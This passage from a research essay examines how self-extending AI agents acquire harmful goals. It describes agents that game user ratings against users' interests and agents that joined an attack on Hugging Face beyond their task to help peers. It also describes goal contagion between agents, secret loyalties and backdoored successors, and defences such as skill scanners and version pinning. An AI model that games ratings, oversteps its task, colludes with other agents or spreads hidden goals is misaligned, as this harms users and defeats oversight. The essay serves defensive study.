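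Routine library upkeep would not necessarily remove the leak either. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) scores each skill on five criteria: how often it helps, whether it duplicates another, whether its output fits the skills that use it, how often it fails, and whether anything checks its output. It then merges duplicates, repairs faulty skills and retires rarely useful ones. This raised success on simulated household tasks to 79.5%, 8.8 percentage points above the best alternative. A hook that works reliably but also copies files to a stranger would score well on most of these criteria.

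A control experiment by Mao and colleagues complicates the explanation. On OpenClaw, they managed the skill library by usefulness alone, with no information about safety. The number of harmful tasks in the new session fell from 21 of 75 to none with EvoSkill but rose from 11 to 12 with AutoSkill. EvoSkill's original library was also weaker, with the agent completing only 30 of the 75 benign tasks, compared with 50 for AutoSkill's. The results likely differed because selecting for usefulness removes an unsafe step when the skill containing it is poor and keeps the step when the skill is good.

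Selection can also erode safety when nobody supplies a malicious task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a program to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds of ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow made three attempts at each problem and combined them into one answer. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to select the more detailed answer, which can be the more harmful one when the request is harmful.

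### Decline without an attacker

Shao and colleagues found that stored experience caused a similar decline. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies. With those summaries in its context, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its rate of harmful completions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

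Turning experience into instructions seems to be part of the cause. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave one model, Qwen3-30B, either skills distilled from successful benign work or the raw records of that work. On three sets of harmful requests, the model took unsafe actions in 86.7%, 30.7% and 66.2% of runs with the skills, compared with 70.7%, 24.8% and 60.0% with the records. The skills also differed from the records in length and wording, so the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gap. Across five models, 100 rounds of refining skills on benign feedback raised benign performance by 9.6 points and unsafe actions by 4.9 points.

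*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that an obvious remedy, storing refusals along with successes, made agents refuse too much.

In these experiments the tester asks for something harmful, so the agents have become less cautious without acquiring a goal of their own. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Its personal assistant handles a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first works on tasks that reward speed or completeness, and it may revise its own files. It and a copy that never revised itself then face the same new tasks, which can be completed safely.

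In the runs that Das and colleagues selected, the self-revising agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their twins failed none. The twins had no failures because the search looked for tests on which the twin stayed safe. Across all the candidate tests that the search produced, which is a fairer comparison, the self-revising agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) and the twins failed 833 (24.3%). That difference is too large to put down to chance, but neither figure is a failure rate for everyday use, because the search kept rewriting tasks to expose failures.

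In the selected runs, agents did worst when they revised their tools and skills, failing 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for agents that revised their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that revised how they handled memory. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

These results are compatible with the 1.5% harm that Mao and colleagues found after purely benign experience, because the two studies count different things. Mao and colleagues looked for one specific harmful outcome in each episode, such as sending configuration files to an outsider, while Das and colleagues counted oversharing, unsupported claims and skipped confirmations. It makes sense that an agent usually learns to commit a particular theft only if someone teaches it, but can pick up carelessness from any user in a hurry.

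### The cheapest gate to close

If every harmful task passes through all three gates, the chance of harm is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(harm, if written and retrieved)

Take AutoSkill on OpenClaw. The agent retrieved an unsafe skill in 34 of the 75 new-session tasks and caused harm in 11. Mao and colleagues don't report how many final libraries contained an unsafe skill, but 43% of the skills that AutoSkill wrote were unsafe, so the first probability was probably close to 1. The product is then about

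1 × 0.45 × 0.32 = 0.15.

Halving any one factor halves the harm, so the best gate to start with is the one that can be narrowed with the smallest loss of useful work.

The formula is only approximate. With EvoSkill on OpenClaw, the agent caused harm in 21 tasks but retrieved a skill marked unsafe in only 19, which would make the last probability greater than 1. Some harm must have come through skills that the judge had marked safe, or by a route that did not appear in the retrieval record.

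Mao and colleagues' defence, SafeEvolve, works on the first two gates. When the agent writes a skill, a model reads it, gives it a risk score and marks any unsafe passages. A second model may delete or narrow those passages but may not add anything. If the repair fails, the original still enters the library with its risk score attached. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk. It retires a skill after two harmful uses, or sooner if the risk score is high enough.

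Averaged over AutoSkill and EvoSkill on OpenClaw, SafeEvolve reduced the share of new-session tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the share that ended in harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. The share of benign tasks completed on OpenClaw also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version, SafeEvolve-UP, replaces a skill with its repaired version only if the repair still works on benign tasks, and suspends doubtful skills before retiring them. With SafeEvolve-UP, 5.3% of new-session tasks ended in harm, and the agents completed 52.0% of benign tasks.

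The AutoSkill results, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, give a rough idea of the drawbacks of each part of the defence. SecureClaw, included for comparison, is an existing set of rule-based protections for OpenClaw.

| Defence (75 new-session tasks) | Unsafe retrievals | Harmful tasks | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 11 | 50 |
| SecureClaw | 29 | 7 | 48 |
| SafeEvolve | 11 | 5 | 35 |
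| SafeEvolve without repair at writing | 6 | 11 | 27 |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 19 | 8 | 52 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 14 | 6 | 47 |

Repairing skills when the agent writes them has the fewest drawbacks. Adding repair to the rest of SafeEvolve prevented six harmful tasks, and the agent completed eight more benign ones. Adding retirement prevented three harmful tasks, but the agent completed 17 fewer benign ones. The difference is plausible because retirement discards the whole skill, while repair removes only one step. Repair also requires only one reading each time the agent writes or revises a skill, however often the agent uses it.

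This ranking is based on small numbers. With EvoSkill, the version without repair completed 14 more benign tasks than the full defence. But SafeEvolve recorded only three repairs with EvoSkill, which could have affected at most three episodes, or nine new-session tasks. At least part of the gap must therefore be due to chance, and chance presumably affected the AutoSkill figures just as much.

Repair does not stop every unsafe skill either, since nearly a quarter of the skills that AutoSkill wrote under SafeEvolve were still unsafe. A company could stop them all by forbidding the agent to keep skills, but it would lose most of the benefit of skill writing. OpenClaw completed 68.0% of new-session tasks with AutoSkill and 24.0% with no skill writing, as scored by an independent judge.

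Zhang and colleagues tested a guard at the last point where a check is possible, just before the agent carries out each action. The guard stops the run if the action looks unsafe. With skills installed, it reduced unsafe actions by half to three-quarters on the three sets of harmful requests, but it also lowered success on benign tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points. Their agents and requests differ from Mao and colleagues', so the losses in success are not directly comparable. The guard has to check every action in every task, which takes more computation than checking skills when they are written, but it can also catch harm that comes from outside the library.

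### A repeated procedure or a changed goal?

Mao and colleagues' results mostly show agents repeating a harmful procedure. "Set up the hooks and send the configuration files out" predicts the agent's behaviour better than "set up the hooks", so on those tasks the effective objective has changed in the sense used here. But a stored procedure explains the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, a tester could block the outside address the agent usually sends files to. An agent trying to export files would look for another way to send them, while one following a stored procedure would probably report an error and move on. Mao and colleagues did not try this. Their new-session tasks involved tools and file types absent from the learning tasks, so the procedures could at least carry over to somewhat different work.

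The closest evidence of a changed goal is what Shao and colleagues call deployment-time reward hacking. They gave models a memory of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance that recorded what the agent had done and how people had rated it. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose whatever had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the company. For example, a customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, and a medical agent suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. None of the models did this without the memory.

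Shao and colleagues wrote those histories by hand, but they also let a customer-service agent build its own history over 100 rounds. The agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety on ten test questions had fallen sharply. The goal "earn high ratings" now seems to predict the agent's choices better than "apply the refund policy fairly".

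Even so, the agent may have learned only a habit of giving refunds, not a goal of getting high ratings. A case where a refund would lower the rating would distinguish the two, but Shao and colleagues do not report one. If the agent has only the habit, deleting its saved entries about refunds should be enough to repair it. If it is pursuing ratings, it may find another way to earn them, so the company would have to look through everything the agent has saved since the ratings began.

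## Could a substituted goal spread far enough to cause a catastrophe?

A substituted goal in one purchasing agent costs one company some money. A catastrophe is harm too large or too sudden for a society to repair by its usual means. To cause one, the goal would have to reach very many agents, or a few that control something vital. It would also have to be more harmful than a preference for supplier B. If a million agents favoured B, the result would be a huge fraud, but people could still buy goods.

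A substituted goal could spread far enough to cause a catastrophe if many agents use the same compromised module (common dependence), if agents pass the goal to one another (contagion), or if agents that help build later agents pass it on to them (succession). Each path requires several conditions to hold at once, and the evidence for those conditions is uneven.

### One module in many agents

When many companies depend on the same skill, the pattern of failures changes more than their average number. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 companies each use a different quote-comparing skill, and each skill has a 1% chance per year of becoming compromised. On average, ten companies are affected a year, and the chance of thirty or more in one year is below one in a million. If all 1,000 use the same skill, the average is still ten a year, but it comes from a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together,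 which an economy would find much harder to work around than ten failures.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical failure of this kind in late 2028. AI agents write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies, and Chinese intelligence operatives corrupt the training data of a leading coding model. The model adds subtle security flaws to software, but only when it detects signs of an American codebase. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the software, and the attackers use the flaws to enter financial, military and industrial systems. The developer discovers the tampering nine months later. By then nobody can tell safe code from unsafe code, and the country has to rewrite years of software.

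This story involves a corrupted base model, which makes it more plausible than the same story about a corrupted skill. A few base models serve a great many agents, while Liu and colleagues found 98,380 skills on just two registries. To do comparable damage, a skill would have to be common among agents that run important systems, stay compromised long enough, and get the base models to follow it.

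The malicious Paperclip skills lasted about three weeks, so a compromised skill can survive for a while. Earlier experiments showed that whether models would follow it depends on the model and the instruction. The least supported premise is that agents with important responsibilities share a module. Install counters can't establish this, because they don't show what the users' agents have permission to do.

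### Agents that infect one another

Yang and colleagues use the term "Viral Agent Loop" for a situation in which one agent's output becomes another's input and an attack spreads without any flaw in the software. Whether it keeps spreading depends on its reproduction number, the average number of agents to which each infected agent passes the goal while most others are still clean:

R = contacts per day × chance of adoption per contact × days retained

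As an invented example, suppose an infected agent contacts 20 others a day, each contact has a 2% chance of passing on the goal, and the agent keeps the goal for five days. The average number of agents it infects is then R = 20 × 0.02 × 5 = 2. One infected agent leads to two, then four, and then 1,024 in the tenth generation, unless there are too few clean agents left to infect. Halving any of the three factors lowers R to 1, and the outbreak stops growing.

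*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition in terms of contacts. If each contact infects with probability p, the goal tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others. Here 1/p is 50, and an infected agent makes 100 contacts in its five days. Even so, if the number of agents that each one infects follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, about a fifth of outbreaks that start from a single agent die out by chance.

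*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an attack would spread if every agent contacted five others per cycle. In tests, agents built on Kimi-K2.5, the most cautious model, adopted the attack 40% of the time, so each infected agent would cause 5 × 0.40 = 2 new infections per cycle. Agents built on MiniMax-M2.5 adopted it 84% of the time, which gives 4.2. These figures don't account for how long an infection lasts. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, so R as defined above would be about 40 for the Kimi agents.

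Cleaned agents can catch the infection again, so the projection settles at a steady share of infected agents:

1 − c/b, where b = ln(1 + new infections per cycle) and c = −ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle)

For the Kimi agents, b is 1.10 and c is 0.05, which leaves about 95% infected. By the same formula, if operators cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, 37% would still be infected. They would have to clean more than two-thirds every cycle to end the outbreak. But the projection treats all agents as alike and equally connected, and real agents are not.

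*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who exchanged reports, code and other files at work or at home. Each person had an AI assistant with a private memory, and the assistants had no direct contact with each other. The researchers hid a goal in one file, with instructions to remember it and pass it on. The goals ranged from saving a false note that the user prefers Coca-Cola to repeatedly running software chosen by the attacker. The main version of the attack relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, to keep the message intact when assistants wrote new files.

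The table gives results for 36 simulated workflows with 3 to 12 assistants each. A chain of two means that the original file infected one assistant, which then infected another assistant.

| Model used by every assistant | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs with a chain of at least two | Runs with a chain of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
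| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

In larger simulations that started with 30 assistants and three infected files, the goal reached 60–80% of the assistants for GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% for the two most susceptible models. Assistants infected early passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. An assistant that read an infected file stored the goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, which is far above the 2% in the invented example. The spread was limited because assistants did not read infected files very often.

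Transmission was also very uneven around the average. Just over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and, through them, eight more. Wiping an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the assistant may read the same file again. For this kind of contagion, "days retained" has to include how long the files last as well as how long the agent's memory does.

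These experiments are good evidence that R can exceed 1, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Every assistant in a simulation used the same model, and the researchers tuned the message separately for each model. An assistant also counted as infected if its memory contained the goal, whether or not the assistant acted on it. Strict limits on outside connections would have blocked the main version of the attack.

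Papadopoulos and colleagues studied goals that spread by persuasion, without such a service. They put one converted agent in a team of six assigned to write software. Messages about protecting whales spread more readily than messages about AI supremacy over people. The supremacy message converted agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but none built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Even among converted Gemini agents, seriously harmful actions were rare.

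They also passed messages along chains of agents whose conversations were erased after each meeting, leaving only their saved files. Agents passed a message on 55% of the time when it was in their standing instructions, compared with 17% when it was only in another file. Over several meetings, some messages kept spreading but lost their original purpose. One began as a case for American dominance and ended as a note about the agents' hardware and operating system. Other messages stayed mostly intact through ten meetings, usually because agents copied them word for word.

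A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected agents to abandon the message. When agents communicated through posts on an imitation social network instead of private messages, the message never spread successfully through persuasion alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread such messages on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any was very successful. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

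The least supported premise in the argument for contagion is that a dangerous goal could stay intact while passing between agents with different models and ordinary defences. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that mild goals can spread among identical agents.

### What the Hugging Face break-in adds

A plan has already spread quickly among agents outside a simulation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of agents on computer security tasks in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 communicated on a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. They recognised that the attack was outside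 their task, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

No compromised module was involved, so this was not latent goal substitution. It is also imperfect evidence of contagion, because OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they already shared a reason to look for ways to cheat. Agents with the same motive may adopt the same plan as soon as they hear of it. A purchasing agent and a medical agent would have less reason to adopt each other's plans.

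Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, suggest that not every agent needs to have the motive beforehand, because an agent may rarely start something harmful yet readily continue what another agent has begun. Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, agents did harm in 0–5% of runs on normal tasks and in 40–95% of runs when they took over another agent's unsafe work in progress. The rate was 5 to 45 percentage points lower when they were asked directly for the same harmful act than when they took over unsafe work.

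Agents in the stock-trading experiments inherited drift from a weaker agent's transcript in a similar way, but here the result was a prohibited action instead of a bad investment. The finding suggests that the chance of adoption can be high even for an agent that looks safe when tested alone. However, Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe work and inserted it themselves. They acknowledge that they did not show agents passing it on from one to the next.

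### Agents that build later agents

Removing a module usually ends its influence, but an agent's own skill library can keep a bad procedure after the module is gone. If an agent with a compromised module writes training code, selects data or grades answers for a new model, the module's goal might also end up in the new model's weights, where uninstalling the module would not remove it.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs. The paper presents the problem in three stages.

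Ken Thompson began with a program that prints a copy of its own source code, and noted that such a program can also copy any amount of extra material. He then pointed out that the C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. To add a new symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer has to tell the compiler once that the symbol stands for character number 11. After that, the source code can use the symbol alone, because the compiled version already contains the number and passes it on to every later version, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

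Thompson altered the compiler to recognise two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations again. He could then delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but any compiler built from it with the corrupt compiler would also be corrupt. He concluded that no amount of "source-level verification" protects people from untrusted code.

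For two decades, this seemed to have no practical answer. Wheeler proposed one in a 2005 paper and generalized it in a 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The tester first uses an unrelated compiler to compile the source code of the compiler that produced the suspect one. The result should behave like the original despite having different machine code, because both come from the same source. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. If the output matches the suspect program bit for bit, the suspect program corresponds to its source.

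To beat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the tester can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC. One assumption is that the compiler that produced the suspect one always gives the same output for the same input. Passing the test means only that a reviewer can read the source code instead of the machine code, and the source could still be harmful.

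Thompson's problem carries over to AI fairly well. The training data and code correspond to the source, the weights correspond to the machine code, and an older model that helps train the new one corresponds to the compiler. But his compiler copied its alterations exactly, while a model would have to teach a goal to its successor, and the goal could weaken or change, as it did in the persuasion experiments.

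Wheeler's answer carries over much less well to AI models. Large training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights twice, so a reviewer can't rely on a bit-for-bit match. Differences introduced by an independent compiler disappear at the second step, because the source code fixes what the program must do. But if a different model selects the training data, the new model will differ for innocent reasons as well as suspicious ones. Even with a perfect match, the reviewer would still have to check the data, which is too large to read and doesn't state plainly how the model will behave.

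The use of independent checks is worth keeping. A developer could have another company's model review training data and code, so that an attacker would have to compromise both models. This is weaker than Wheeler's proof because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and could be compromised by the same poisoned data.

### Secret loyalties

The most developed argument for spread through successor models concerns secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises a scenario by Davidson in which such models take over AI research, tamper with training so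 that their successors share the loyalty, and eventually seize power for the actor they serve.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish secret loyalties from simple backdoors, which need a trigger, and from general political bias, which ordinary tests can detect fairly easily. A sophisticated loyalty would be active across many situations, and the model would plan for itself how to serve it. In June 2026, they judged that models still lacked the awareness and agency for this, but simpler versions already exist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can train a loyalty into models with public weights so that auditors who see only the models' answers miss it. It also mentions a deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This is a form of favouritism, but it doesn't show that the model planned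 to advance that person's interests.

A reader commenting on *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* objects that "loyalty" is a poor fit for systems that lack a person's continuity. The objection matters less if one asks only which goal best predicts behaviour, because a model that starts afresh in every session can still favour the same actor every time. Continuity would matter more for a long plan, which the model would have to reconstruct from files or work out again in each session.

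Succession requires AI to do enough of the work of building AI. This premise has strong support. Banerjee and Aarne cite company reports that AI wrote 25–30% of new code at major technology firms, and the creator of Anthropic's coding agent said AI wrote all of his code in December 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It also does some of the research. An AI agent ran the search for the messages in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, with people steering it, and METR's investigators delegated much of their analysis to agents they describe as often unreliable. However, writing code under supervision gives a model less influence than deciding what its successor learns.

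There is also evidence that small or indirect changes to training data can affect a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave, and found that such text contributes to misalignment. Text that older models write about AI could therefore influence later models trained on it.

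Neither result shows a model passing a particular goal to its successor during ordinary development work. That is the least supported premise of succession, especially since the goal would also have to survive later training and lead the successor to pass it on in turn. The 250 documents produced a specific behaviour that the experimenters had chosen, and the text about AI shifted a broad tendency. A lasting loyalty would have to be as specific as the backdoor and as broad as the tendency.

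### Why it may not happen

Most attackers so far have wanted money, and a criminal gains little from a catastrophe. But others also have reasons to compromise agents. Banerjee and Aarne consider states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI systems, and whoever published the Project Exodus skills wanted agents to recruit other agents, though there is no evidence that any did. An attacker who only wants money could also lose control of a message that copies itself. Still, the lack of financial gain leaves fewer likely attackers, and they need much more skill than the publisher of a fake cryptocurrency tool.

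Differences between agents offer more protection. If half the agents in the invented example never adopt the goal, only half of an infected agent's contacts can pass it on, and R falls from 2 to 1. In general, an outbreak stops growing once a fraction 1 − 1/R of agents is immune, which is 50% when R is 2 and 75% when R is 4. This protection works well only if agents mix freely. A company that uses the same model for all its agents could have a serious outbreak even if most agents elsewhere are immune.

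Stronger models also tend to refuse more often, but not reliably. In the chain experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues spread messages that told agents to perform an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 trial runs to find a message that spread well among GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Its search on Grok 4.6 ended after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. Better models seem to make an attack more expensive without ruling it out, which is a better defence against petty criminals than against states.

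People may also notice a crude goal before it spreads far. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a standard classifier flagged every infected memory and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. OpenClaw, the agent program in the experiments, ran no such check by default, so the protection exists only where someone has turned it on.

Refusal and detection create a dilemma for an attacker, because a goal has to look harmless to spread but do serious harm to cause a catastrophe. An attacker could get around this with a goal that is harmless in each agent but dangerous when many agents share it. If a million coding agents came to prefer the same obscure code library, each choice would look reasonable, but whoever controlled the library could later compromise all of their software at once. The experiments make it plausible that such a mild preference could spread, but the argument that this could lead to a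 catastrophe still relies on hypothetical scenarios.

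## Can a substituted goal be found before it acts?

Existing checks catch many crude substitutions before they do harm, but none reliably catches a mild preference like the one for supplier B. A builder can scan a module's text and code, verify where it came from, or compare the agent's behaviour with and without it. If the module consists of weights, the builder can also look inside the model.

### Scanning skills

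Guo and colleagues ran twelve scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. The malicious set included their 703 skills from ClawHub, but a language model wrote 3,214 of the others so that the set would cover many kinds of attack. The table shows the three best set-ups overall, which all use a language model, and one that relies on fixed rules.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Caught when the attack was only in the instructions | Benign skills flagged |
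|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | 97.6% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with language model) | 92.7% | 83.1% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.8% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (rules only) | 35.6% | 18.7% | 384 |

The best scanner missed only 64 malicious skills but flagged nearly a quarter of the benign ones. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged just four benign skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones.

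According to the paper's abstract, the best scanner "collapses" on instruction attacks, but the detailed results show that the other scanners collapsed, not the best one. Two of the three language-model scanners caught only about a third of the skills that put biased or false content into an agent's output, the category closest to the table-making skill.

These attacks are hard to spot because benign skills also give the agent a role, rules for its replies and a goal. The sign of an attack is instructions that don't serve the task the skill advertises. Installing a helper program makes sense for a skill that converts video, for example, but not for one that lays out quotes in a table.

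*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) notes that ordinary defences against prompt injection fail on agent skills because a skill consists of instructions. One of these defences flagged every skill in Guo and colleagues' test, both malicious and benign.

The best scanner's 97.6% score probably overstates how well it would do against a careful attacker. The generated attacks drew on published collections of malicious prompts, which scanners may already detect. The test set also includes attacks that an agent noticed and refused, so it favours attacks that a language model can recognise.

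### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a registry scans 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed in their survey. That makes 160 malicious skills and 99,840 benign ones. At the rates above, the best scanner catches about 157 of the malicious skills and flags about 23,400 of the benign ones. The share of alarms that are true is

157 / (157 + 23,400) ≈ 0.7%,

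or one in 150. If a person needed five minutes to review each alarm, the whole job would take nearly 2,000 hours. For half of the alarms to be true, the scanner could flag only about six benign skills in 4,000, instead of 937.

Adding more scanners doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tried flagging a skill only when three different tools agreed. This cut false alarms to 1.2% to 1.6% of benign skills, but it caught only about 36% of the malicious ones. In the example, about one alarm in 25 would be correct, and the registry would miss more than 100 malicious skills.

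This calculation is rough because it combines rates from different collections, and the 0.16% figure is a lower bound from two other registries. If the actual share were ten times higher, about 6% of alarms would be correct. The benign skills were the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub, which may be easier or harder to judge than ordinary ones. Guo and colleagues treated them as benign because they were popular and had passed ClawHub's screening, so some of the "false" alarms could be correct. Because that screening already uses VirusTotal, it also makes VirusTotal look better than it is.

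Scans of real registries have produced far fewer false alarms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, built a scanner that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts. It can detect, for example, that one file reads a password and another sends it away. In a test on 200 skills, it wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. When the researchers ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620. Reviewers confirmed that 400 of these were malicious, so at most 220 (about 0.15% of all the skills scanned) were false alarms.

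Etteib and colleagues also kept the number of alarms low. Their method selects the passages of a skill that receive the most attention from a small model, and a larger model judges only those passages. They scanned about 134,000 skills and flagged 359. Of these, reviewers found 131 that were malicious and another 80 designed for attacking other people's systems. They report a precision of 83%, which doesn't match these counts. The malicious skills make up 36% of those flagged, or 59% if the attack tools are included.

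A registry can therefore reduce false alarms to a number people can review. But neither scan measured how many malicious skills it missed, and Etteib and colleagues chose a strict threshold that had produced no false alarms in the laboratory. Tracing data would not expose the table-making skill either, because it can favour B without sending secrets anywhere.

### Checking where a module came from

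A registry or a company can also check where a module came from and whether anyone has changed it. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these files. Version pinning ties an agent to one version of a module, identified by a hash. A hash is a short string computed from the module's files, and it changes if they do. An attestation is a signed record of how someone built the files or what software a computer is running.

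None of these shows that a module is harmless. If the author of the table-making skill signed it and the company pinned it, the agent would still favour B. But pinning does keep a review valid for longer. The Paperclip skills were harmless for their first six days, so a company that pinned them then would have kept the harmless version.

Many agents lack even this protection. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plug-ins, which bundle skills and other add-ons, that are updated without version pinning or a hash. Reinstalling one fetches whatever its repository (the publisher's online store of files) contains at that moment. Red Hat also points out that trust passes from a skill to a command, then to a script and a tool server, so pinning the skill does not pin the server.

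In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that pinning could fail even where marketplaces used it. Its report, *Plugin4Shell*, found that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plug-in but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plug-in's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex also updated plug-ins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace an installed plug-in without the user doing anything.

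The flaw can be fixed with one extra check: the agent compares the files it received with the pin and stops if they differ. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* on 21 September that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw and Microsoft had not. Google did not plan to fix it because it was retiring Gemini CLI. AIR had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger because it sells its own marketplace, but the fixes by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the flaw was real. A marketplace could not have fully solved the problem, because only the agent can check which files it is about to run.

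An honest author can also lose control of a module. AIR reports that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. The original author's reputation doesn't predict what the new owner will publish, although a working version pin would keep the earlier version in place.

Provenance checks work best for modules that are fixed files, such as skills and adapters. A tool server runs on someone else's computer and can change its behaviour at any time. Molecule AI, an agent platform, plans to have authors sign each tool's name, description and input format, and to reject a connection if any of these have changed since the last verified session. This would detect a rewritten description, but not a server that began to overstate B's reliability in its results.

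A memory is even harder to pin to a fixed version because it is supposed to change. If the purchasing agent writes its own skill based on a month of biased orders, the skill's origin looks trustworthy because the company's own agent wrote it.

### Comparing behaviour with and without the module

The with-and-without test is the most promising way to detect the table-making skill, because the tester doesn't have to recognise anything suspicious in the skill's text. But the test can miss a preference that appears only under certain conditions, and even many clean results only put an upper limit on how often a fault is likely to occur in the kind of work tested.

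A tester can vary the obvious conditions, such as the date, the size of the order and the identity of the user. But ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and the condition that triggers the substituted goal may be an arbitrary phrase that only the attacker knows.

The number of possible installed sets grows just as quickly. Twenty modules can form 2²⁰ different sets, or more than a million. A company that always uses the same twenty doesn't need to test every combination. It can compare the full set with a clean baseline and look for the responsible module only if the results differ.

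One simple way to look for a substituted goal is to add each module alone to the clean agent, but this misses any effect that needs two modules, such as the earlier pair of mild preferences for B. Another is to remove each module in turn from the full set. This would catch that pair, since removing either module makes A the most likely choice again. But it fails if two modules can each produce the preference independently, because removing one leaves the other in place.

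Using both methods on twenty modules requires testing 42 sets: the empty set, the full set, twenty sets with one module and twenty with one missing. These tests can fail to identify the cause. If any two of three modules are enough to make the agent favour B, adding just one won't produce the preference and removing just one won't stop it. Comparing the full and empty sets would still show that something was wrong.

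The results also go out of date. If each of the twenty modules receives one update a month, the company has a new set to test almost every working day. A self-extending agent may change its set between the test and the next order. A registry's operators have an even harder task, because they don't know what else their users have installed.

### Looking inside models and adapters

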